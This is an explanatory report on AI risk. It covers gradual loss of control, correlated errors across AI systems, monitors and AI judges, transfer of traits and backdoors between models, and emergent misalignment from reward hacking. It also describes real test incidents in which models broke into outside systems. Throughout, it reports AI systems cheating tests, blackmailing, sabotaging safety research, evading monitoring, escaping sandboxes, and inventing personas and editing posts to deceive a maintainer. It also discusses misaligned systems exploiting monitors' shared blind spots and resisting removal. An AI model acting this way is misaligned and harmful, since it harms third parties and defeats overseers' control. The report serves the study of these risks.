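In Christiano's gradual account, official measures improve while the things they are supposed to measure don't. For example, reported crime falls but the number of burglaries doesn't. In Critch's account, companies with hardly any human staff trade more and more with each other, auditors can't follow the trade, and governments loosen their rules to attract it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, workers' share of output should fall far below 60%, and governments should come to depend on taxes from AI companies. None of these signs would be conclusive. Workers' share could also fall in a good future in which people owned the AI companies and voted to share the profits.

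The public might see no sign of a takeover by a single system. Research inside one laboratory could speed up enormously while its products changed very little. The laboratory's staff would be best placed to notice, but a misaligned system would have a strong incentive to behave well in front of them.

### How a gradual loss could make a joint failure worse

People could also lose control gradually and then suffer a joint failure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a route in which minor disruptions accumulate and weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. In a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, which Jedlička summarises, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken institutions until society collapses. Christiano's post also combines gradual loss of control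 with a joint failure, because AI systems that seek influence can gain it during the gradual phase by being useful.

If one fault disabled every AI system in a country's food supply, far fewer people might be able to repair the damage after twenty years of relying on AI than at the start. Early on, the people who used to plan deliveries are still around, and warehouse workers know where everything is. Twenty years later, few people may have learned these jobs, and robots may have filled the warehouses in an order that no person can follow. Officials may also find out late that the shelves are empty, because AI systems have learned to keep the figures officials watch looking good.

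By then the AI systems might also be strong enough to prevent their own removal, as Christiano warned in his interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). People might hesitate to remove them even if they still could. In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell compare humans who depend on AI to ants that feed on acacia trees and lose the ability to digest anything else. They think even a well-organised shutdown of the production web would bring decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. A government that suspected a shared flaw in its AI systems might therefore leave them running until the flaw caused a failure.

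## Whether AI systems make the same errors

A single flaw shared by every AI system on a power grid is much more dangerous than ten flaws that each affect one system. Since the 1980s, engineers have studied whether separately built programs fail together, and researchers have recently repeated some of that work with AI models. They find that AI models share errors far more often than they would by chance. They disagree about whether models make more similar errors as they improve, and about how much combining models from different companies helps.

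### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Engineers who need very reliable software sometimes ask several teams to write the same program from the same specification, without talking to each other. A computer then runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The benefit of this method, called N-version programming, depends on the versions failing independently. If three versions each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.03% of inputs.

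*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile at an incoming threat. On a million random inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would. Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson described it as a test of one aspect of the method, the independence of failures. Extra versions can still help when programs tend to fail together, but they help less than they would if failures were independent.

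A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained why separate work is not enough. Some inputs are hard for everyone. Let t(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability t(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t),

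where E[t] is the average failure rate and Var(t) measures how much the difficulty varies from one input to another. Independence would give only the term (E[t])². Since a variance is never negative, the versions can match independence only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose two teams build separate versions of a system without communicating or sharing anything except the task. If 2% of inputs are hard, and each version fails only on a random half of those, each fails 1% of the time. Both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.5% of all inputs, which is fifty times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent.

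Voting doesn't help in this example. On a hard input, each version is as likely to be wrong as right, so a majority of three is wrong half the time and the group fails on 1% of all inputs, the same as a single version. If each version failed on 60% of the hard inputs, voting would make things worse, because a majority of three would be wrong on about 65% of them. Monitors do better if one alarm is enough. Ten monitors with the same 50% chance of missing a hard case would all miss about one input in 50,000, unless they were copies that always gave the same answer.

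Eckhardt and Lee treated the versions as a random sample from one pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller later considered teams that had to use different methods, so that inputs that were hard for one team might be easy for another. In the example, if each method had its own hard 2% of inputs and the two sets didn't overlap, the versions would never fail together. In theory, then, deliberately using different methods can make joint failures rarer than they would be if the versions failed independently.

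It is hard to test whether two very reliable systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical software needs. If two versions of a program each fail on one in a million inputs, and their failures are independent, both will fail on about one input in a trillion. A laboratory would need about three trillion tests without a joint failure to be 95% confident that the rate is that low, which would take about 95 years at a thousand tests per second. A company that gave AI control of a power grid would presumably want systems this reliable, so it would have to rely on indirect evidence that they don't share a flaw.

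### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs largely by themselves. They gave the original missile specification to 23 models running in five agent systems and asked for a version in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests.

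On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed and the worst failed 10,469 times. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. The excess was much larger among programs in the same language. For example, at least two of the 18 Python programs failed together on 419 inputs, compared with 24 expected under independence.

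Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The program has to check whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is enormous, although a much smaller one would contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. There were 158 pairs of programs that came from different agent systems and had each failed at least once. In 87 of these pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

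Voting still removed most of the failures peculiar to one program. When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. But almost a third of the groups still failed on some inputs, and the figures suggest that nearly all of these groups failed on the same 419, where many programs made the same mistake.

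This was a single specification that has been public for decades, so the models may have learned from the same published solutions. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used a much wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages for 224 problems of the kind used in programming contests, excluding those too easy or too hard to be informative. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. On extreme inputs, such as the largest number a problem allows, the figure was 72%.

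In the same study, a majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, where 1 means solving every problem completely. If the programs had failed independently, reliability would have reached roughly 0.95, so voting achieved 44% of the possible gain. When all five programs came from the same model, it achieved only 24%.

However, the mixed groups were not more reliable overall. Groups of five from a single model reached 0.94, compared with 0.91 for mixed groups. Nogueira and colleagues explain that strong programs with similar errors can be very reliable even though combining them helps little. An operator who replaces a strong model with a weak one just for variety could end up with more failures.

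### The costs of everyone choosing the same model

Kleinberg and Raghavan gave the best-known theoretical account of this problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). They proved that decision-makers can be worse off as a group if they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each one's own judgement. Suppose an algorithm wrongly rejects 10% of good job applicants, while each employer's own staff wrongly reject 15%. Each employer makes fewer mistakes with the algorithm, but if three employers all use it, the same 10% of good applicants are rejected by all three. If the three staffs judged independently instead, only about 0.3% of good applicants would be rejected by all three.

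In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) extended earlier work on shared algorithms to systems that share components. They compared how often every system failed the same person with how often this would happen if the systems failed independently. Systems that shared training data consistently produced more of these shared failures. Results for systems built on the same base model were mixed, and depended heavily on how developers had adapted the model to each task. Two products with the same base model may therefore make different errors, but an operator would be unwise to assume that they do.

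### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one widely used set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

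Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*. Accurate models agree often simply because they are right, so Goel and colleagues needed a measure that allows for accuracy. It has the form

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement),

where expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were independent. Two models that are each 90% accurate on four-option questions should agree on about 81% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, the measure is about 0.46. Goel and colleagues found that it tends to rise as models become more capable.

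Mistakes in the tests could produce part of this trend. If a test has 1,000 questions and the official answer to 20 of them is wrong, good models will answer those 20 correctly and all be marked wrong. Those 20 questions make up 5% of the recorded errors for a model that misses 380 others, but half for a model that misses only 20 others. The better models' errors would therefore look more alike even if their real mistakes were no more similar.

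Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend in programming. On their measure, zero means two models fail together as often as chance predicts. Claude 3.0 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2, two of the weaker models, scored 2.40 as a pair, while GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.80. Nogueira and colleagues suggest that weaker models rely on the same generic solutions, while stronger ones differ more in how they handle the details of a problem. Multiple-choice tests may hide such differences because they offer only a few wrong answers.

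Both results could be correct for the tasks the researchers used. None of these researchers tested the strongest models in use today, so it is unclear whether further progress will make errors more or less alike. The evidence that models from different companies share some errors is much stronger, because it comes from several tasks and several measurement methods.

### Forecasters and traders

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of each of 568 events, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some random variation.

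The figure is less informative than it looks because Spiro calculates each error by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't) from the forecast, so the same outcome enters both models' errors. Suppose that 40% of events happen and that two models make independent random guesses that average 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.86. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models' forecasts were too high, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

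Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied trading decisions. They showed seven models the same 64 market scenarios and recorded how much each model bought or sold. A good trader buys when the price is below an asset's true value and sells when it is above, so they subtracted the part of each decision that this gap explained and compared the remainders. If the remainders of N traders each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

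(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding traders reduces only the part of the variance that is divided by N. In the data, a single model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging even an unlimited number of models could not have brought the variance below 0.010.

The remainders were more strongly correlated when the two models were more capable. Whether the same company had built them made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using more models from more providers "does not address the dominant driver" of correlated failures.

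Ross and colleagues' data are too limited to support such a strong conclusion. The models came from four companies, with at most two from each, so only three of the 21 pairs shared a provider, and a real effect of sharing one could easily go undetected. The remainders also include reactions to price trends and analysts' opinions, and two good traders may react to these in the same way without either being wrong. Their appendix describes a model in which mixing families does remove the correlation that comes from shared architecture and training, but not the correlation that comes from shared circumstances, such as reading the same news.

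They also simulated a market to test the effect of shared circumstances. When the AI traders had accurate information, they kept the price closer to the true value than traders who bought and sold at random. Then every trader received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and recommending trades based on a lower figure. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market of random traders. The share of trades in the right direction fell from 100% to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest general ability scores of the three.

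Each simulation used copies of one model, so the simulations didn't test whether a mixture of models would have resisted the false comments better. They do show that an attacker could make many AI systems fail together without changing their weights, if the systems all rely on the same source of information.

### AI that checks AI

A shared error matters most when one system is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. A company that used such a judge to choose its next model would tend to pick one the judge was poorly suited to check.

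Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the idea to software. Companies increasingly use AI to write programs, defend them against attackers and look for their weaknesses, and they may use the same family of models for all three jobs. Ghanem adapts Eckhardt and Lee's formula to this case. Let b(x) be the chance that the builder introduces a flaw in situation x, and t(x) the chance that the tester misses it. A flaw then escapes with probability

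E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t).

The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive if the tester tends to miss flaws in the same situations where the builder tends to make them. Verification standards usually try to ensure independence by requiring the tester to be a separate organisation with its own management and budget. But the two organisations may still license the same model, and they would then share the model's blind spots while meeting the standard.

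Ghanem proposes measuring the problem directly by comparing how often a tester misses the builder's flaws with how often it misses flaws from other sources. Suppose a testing model misses 10% of the flaws that engineers plant but 40% of those that the builder model makes, a ratio of 4. If the builder leaves a flaw in 5% of its programs, 2% of programs will be released with an undetected flaw, while a company that had evaluated the tester only on planted flaws would expect 0.5%. A weaker tester from a different model family might miss 25% of both kinds. It would look worse on planted flaws, but only 1.25% of programs would be released with an undetected flaw.

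Nobody has yet measured this ratio across building, defending and testing together. Ghanem claims that the three roles fail together, but he calls this a hypothesis. He bases it mainly on studies of programs that fail on the same inputs and studies of models that judge other models.

### Whether safety techniques share weaknesses

The same reasoning applies to the techniques that developers use to make AI safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If safety breaks down only when all ten fail, and they fail independently, the chance of a breakdown is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is still 10%.

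They assessed seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. The table gives their verdicts on six of the techniques and four of the conditions. (Their own table and text disagree about the seventh technique, iterated amplification, in which people break a hard task into easier ones for AI systems to do.)

| Technique | The model learns early to deceive | AI systems collude | Judging work is as hard as doing it | Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over |
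|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rate the model's answers | may fail | unaffected | may fail | may fail |
| Another AI rates the answers | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| A weaker AI or a person trains a stronger AI | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| Two AI systems debate before a human judge | unaffected | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| Researchers adjust concepts inside the network | may fail | unaffected | unaffected | may fail |
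| "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts but pursues no goals | unaffected | unclear | unaffected | unaffected |

The techniques in the top three rows are the easiest to use with today's models, but they have nearly the same weaknesses because they all train a model on somebody's judgement of its work. Dung and Mai think that combining debate with adjustments inside the network is more promising, since each can work under conditions where the other may fail. Both could still fail if a model behaved well in training and differently afterwards. "Scientist AI" avoids most of the failure conditions in theory, but Dung and Mai expect such systems to be much less capable, so companies would have a strong incentive to build something else.

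These verdicts are judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They also left out monitoring, safety tests and legal controls, which may fail in different ways. Two techniques vulnerable to the same condition won't necessarily fail on the same occasion. For example, a debate may expose an error that a person rating the answer alone would have missed. Their analysis can help identify where to look for a common cause, but it can't provide the correlation needed to calculate the risk.

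Dung and Mai conclude that when developers combine several techniques, a mediocre technique with unusual weaknesses may add more safety than a better one that fails when the others do. They therefore want researchers to prioritize techniques that differ from the leading ones.

### Ways to make errors less alike

Giving the same model different instructions is the easiest way to try to reduce shared failures, but it barely helps. Nogueira and colleagues asked models to write programs with a plain solution, step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional approach. Programs written under different instructions shared failures almost as much as programs written under the same ones. Changing the programming language helped slightly more.

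Training several models on the same data helps with some errors but not others. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by random choices during training from those caused by gaps in the data. If a model gets a case wrong only because of an unlucky random choice, a retrained model may well get it right, but if the data contain no example of the case, every retrained model is likely to get it wrong.

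Suppose one grid fault in a thousand is of a rare type, and a developer trains ten monitors on the same records of 1,000 faults. The records have a 37% chance of containing no fault of this type, in which case all ten monitors may miss it. The chance falls to 5% with 3,000 records and to about 0.1% with 7,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, better training methods can't remove this need for more data. Independent data may be hard to find for large language models, because their developers all train on much the same public text.

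The voting experiments show that using models from different companies gives a partial improvement. The gain depends heavily on the choice of models, since some pairs make the same errors far more often than others. Ghanem therefore recommends measuring how often each pair makes the same errors instead of relying on different brand names, and measuring again whenever a company updates either model.

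A bigger change is to use checks that don't rely on a trained model. Programmers have tools that search code for known kinds of mistake or feed a program random inputs until it crashes. They can sometimes prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. These tools don't learn from the internet, so there is no reason to expect them to miss the same errors as a language model. But each detects only certain kinds of fault, and none can check whether the specification itself is right. In the missile experiment, Ron and colleagues traced some failures to a passage that didn't make clear how to calculate an angle. Anyone who based a proof on a misreading of that passage would have accepted a program that calculated the angle incorrectly.

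Human reviewers could provide another independent check, but those who see an AI system's verdict before forming their own tend to adopt it. Ghanem recommends that reviewers judge first and see the verdict afterwards. Spiro tested whether forecasters on Metaculus moved towards the models' views after ChatGPT was released in 2022, and found no significant effect once he allowed for everyone learning more about the events. His test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he estimated. The forecasters were also unusually skilled, and ordinary office staff may rely on AI much more.

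### What makes shared errors more likely

Systems are most likely to make the same errors if they are copies of one model or if their developers used the same training data. Rare and extreme situations increase this risk, so AI monitors may be less reliable in an emergency. Systems with no components in common can still make the same errors if they all receive unclear instructions or false information. Greater capability may raise or lower the correlation between errors, depending on the task. Operators can lower it by combining models whose errors they have compared, using some checks that work in a completely different way, keeping sources of information separate, and having people judge cases before seeing the AI's answer.

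Systems can make the same error without sharing an aim. The missile programs that calculated the wrong circle were not serving any aim by doing so, and a programmer could correct all of them in the same way. If they had been pursuing a common aim, blocking one way to achieve it might have led them to try another. Measurements of correlated error can't distinguish these cases, because they record only that several systems were wrong at once.

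Shared errors could still help misaligned systems take control. If a thousand honest monitors share a blind spot, a few misaligned systems that discover it could exploit it without any monitor raising an alarm. The joint takeover that Christiano describes would then need far fewer systems to take part deliberately.

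## Whether AI systems acquire the same unwanted aims

The joint takeover Christiano describes requires many AI systems to have unwanted aims. The systems could share one aim, or have different aims that all conflict with human control.

AI systems could acquire the same aim in four ways. They may be copies of one model. They may have a common base model, or one may have learned from text that another wrote. Their developers may have rewarded them for similar results. Commercial pressure may also push rival developers to use the same methods, even if they share no models or data. The evidence is strongest for copies and weakest for commercial pressure. Researchers can't yet reliably identify a model's aims from its weights, so they infer them from what the model does in many situations.

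### Copies of the same model

All copies of a model share any unwanted aim, but whether a copy acts on it depends on its situation. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the open model Qwen to favour wolves while its standing instructions said it was ChatGPT. When they later asked about its favourite animal under the same instructions, 98% of its answers mentioned wolves. When the instructions said it was Qwen, fewer than 1% did.

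Copies that do different jobs under different instructions may therefore behave so differently that a shared aim shows in only some of them. That could protect people, because the others would keep working normally. But the aim might also have no effect in any copy until they all encountered the same event or kind of task, and an operator who had tested them only under ordinary instructions would have had no warning.

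### Traits that pass from one model to another

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output seems unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the original experiment and repeat it with variations. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, then ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and use the remaining lists to train a "student" that starts from the same base model as the teacher. The student never sees the instruction about owls, but it often begins to name the owl as its favourite animal and to mention owls in answers to everyday questions.

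Cloud and colleagues explained this by the common starting point. In a simplified version of their argument, d is the small change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher, and J is a matrix that gives the effect of small weight changes on the model's outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about Jd. Training the student to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's moves its weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

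d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|²,

which can't be negative. So the student's first steps take it towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the training examples are about. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs respond differently to weight changes, and nothing guarantees an overlap.

Experiments mostly suggest that a model picks up unrelated traits from another model's outputs only when the two share a base model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student was trained on numbers generated by a teacher from another family, OLMo, that had a preference for cats. The student named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the same pattern for a skill. Training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from about 27% to 60% when both had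 the same base model. A student from another family reached 9.5%, about the same as the 9.3% reached by a similar student trained on an unskilled teacher's answers.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked for weaker effects by running thousands of trials on small models. They counted a trial as a success if the student favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a comparison group did, where the teacher had no such preference. The table gives some of their results, with effect sizes in percentage points.

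| Teacher and student | Successful trials | Median effect in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights but the same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and a different order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
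| Models of different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models is therefore possible but usually slight. These models have about 160 million to a billion weights, so the exact figures may differ for commercial systems, which have far more.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is within one model. Nief and colleagues called it a fragile by-product of LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of all the model's weights, and found that it vanished when they trained the whole model. Feng and colleagues found the same at moderate amounts of data. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, and a fully trained student only 3%. But transfer grew with the number of different examples, and the main difference with full training was that it needed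 far more of them. That weakens the claim that the effect is fragile, because companies can train on enormous amounts of AI-written text.

Some preferences do pass between different companies' models through ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues describe experiments by Draganov and others in which a teacher model had a preference, such as admiration for the United Kingdom. The teacher answered everyday requests, and a filter removed every answer that referred to the country. Student models from other families, trained on the remaining answers, still acquired such preferences. Later work found that the text contained faint traces of the preference, which people and AI judges could often spot. A company that trains on a rival's output might therefore pass a trait to its own model, but it would have some chance of noticing.

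Favouring owls is very different from wanting to be free of human control. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that most of these studies use teachers that like something, so their results don't show whether the student acquires the liking or only a habit of mentioning the subject. A student whose teacher hates owls might talk about them just as much. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes acquire a trait similar but not identical to the teacher's. Other researchers have transferred backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular signal sets off. Backdoors are closer to what would matter in a takeover.

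### Rewards that teach cheating

A model can also acquire a broad trait from narrow training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began to give harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers have since found this effect, called emergent misalignment, in several model families and with other kinds of training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven, since a model may answer some questions badly and others normally.

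No company would train a product to write insecure code in secret, but many train models on coding tasks with tests that a model can fool. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on such tasks. The models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result on a Llama model from Meta. They trained it on 103 programming problems with tests they had made wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before any test ran or by writing the expected answers into the code, and the instructions hinted at both tricks. Jose and Stastny then placed the trained models in invented situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that could detect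 misalignment. In another, it could frame a human trader to increase its own influence. Misbehaviour rose only in the training runs where the model learned to cheat.

Whether learning to cheat leads to wider misbehaviour seems to depend on how the model interprets cheating. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this case, the models still cheated, but their wider behaviour stayed about as good as that of models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues, however, saw no measurable benefit from this method in the models they tested. Jose and Stastny tried to change the interpretation before the model learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as helpful to developers. When asked, the model gave answers that agreed with the documents. After it learned to cheat, though, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment,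 compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not been trained on the documents.

Their explanation is that the model already associated cheating with bad character and that the documents failed to break the association. Other documents did create a new association, however. When they linked cheating with particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat adopted those views. If this holds generally, the aims that a cheating model acquires depend partly on the documents it was trained on earlier. Developers train on much the same public text, so separate companies that make the same mistake with rewards might end up with models that go wrong in similar ways, even if they never share weights. That is an inference from experiments on one model.

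AI systems would be more likely to acquire the same unwanted aims if their developers used the same grader. Suppose two companies use the same AI model to mark their own models' work, and it gives higher marks when a model says it has checked its answer. Both companies would then train their models to say they had checked answers when they had not.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company trained a large model on 80 real tasks from its own training that it knew models could cheat on. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. It also tried repeatedly to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Ordinary training would include a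 much smaller share of such tasks, so the experiment shows that they can cause severe misbehaviour but not how often they do.

### The same pressures at rival companies

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its systems could check them. Other companies that rush to expand this kind of training could independently develop the same problem, but they can choose how to respond to it. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them as faulty, though it admits that human reviewers still dismissed some correct warnings. A company that skipped such a review would probably train a model more inclined to cheat.

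*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) found stable differences in disposition among 18 models from six developers, which would not be expected if commercial pressure made all developers' models alike. The models chose between responses in scenarios involving, for example, a user's mistaken beliefs. The developers' rankings were fairly consistent across 14 measures of undesirable behaviour, scoring 0.53 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Anthropic's models came first or second on 13 of the 14 measures. Meta's came fifth on ten, though one small model accounted for much of that.

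Rankings of AI models by bias call for caution. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten tests of gender bias about occupations to ten leading models. The tests could show that the bias existed, but they ranked the models differently. Models from rival companies can therefore share a fault, while the differences between them depend heavily on how researchers measure it.

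*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), the best-known comparison of serious misbehaviour, placed models from several developers in the same invented office scenarios. A model might learn, for example, that the company planned to replace it and that the manager responsible had a secret. Models from every developer sometimes chose harmful acts such as blackmail, which is evidence that the problem is not specific to one company's training. But the researchers designed the scenarios so that a harmful act was the obvious way to succeed. The models may therefore have acted alike because of the scenarios rather than because they had acquired the same aims.

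### Break-ins during safety tests

The same difficulty affects the most serious real incidents. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations' computers during tests run by one contractor, the security firm Irregular. The models were attempting exercises in which they had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular's test environment was supposed to be sealed off from the internet but wasn't. (The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July was different, because they used an unknown software flaw to escape.)

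Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detail. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In the last, an experimental model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

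Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. One company had the same name as a fictional target, and Gemini guessed a password to get in, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. It found login details for the other two in public files. Meta described a similar clash of names, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Irregular called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

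The shared test explains much of the similarity, because it gave every model internet access and an instruction to attack something. Anthropic's instructions also wrongly stated that there was no internet access, so a model had some reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise. The name clashes may even have come from the same fictional company. The incidents are therefore closer to one piece of evidence of a common aim than to three independent ones.

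The models responded differently to evidence that a target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real in all four runs and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Anthropic's experimental model stopped. Gemini also stopped in all three cases, according to Google's account in ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The three Anthropic models thus differed from one another as much as any of them differed from Gemini. Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison.

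The companies also had reasons to blame the test. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google did not consider its case misalignment. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, it still blamed its security arrangements but also named two alignment problems: its models had explained away inconvenient evidence and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Better test security would have prevented these break-ins without correcting either problem.

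METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has looked for such problems inside AI companies. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, it gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people knowing.

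This is better evidence than the break-ins that worrying motives are not confined to one developer, because it doesn't rest on one contractor's mistake. But agents could have different motives for a rogue deployment. One might want more computing time to finish its task, while another might want to avoid a check it expected to fail. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also advises reviewers to examine whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. If every company trained its models to stop misbehaving visibly, the models would look alike whether or not they still had unwanted aims.

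### Seven models on the same exercise

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally came closer to a controlled comparison. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, having deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the exercise. Mythos 5 carried out 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the other two.

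In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Counting actions exaggerates the difference between the models, because most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so counting runs is fairer. Mythos 5 strayed in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their combined 44. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally likely to stray and the runs were independent, there would be only about a 2% chance that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for at most one of the ten runs in which either model strayed.

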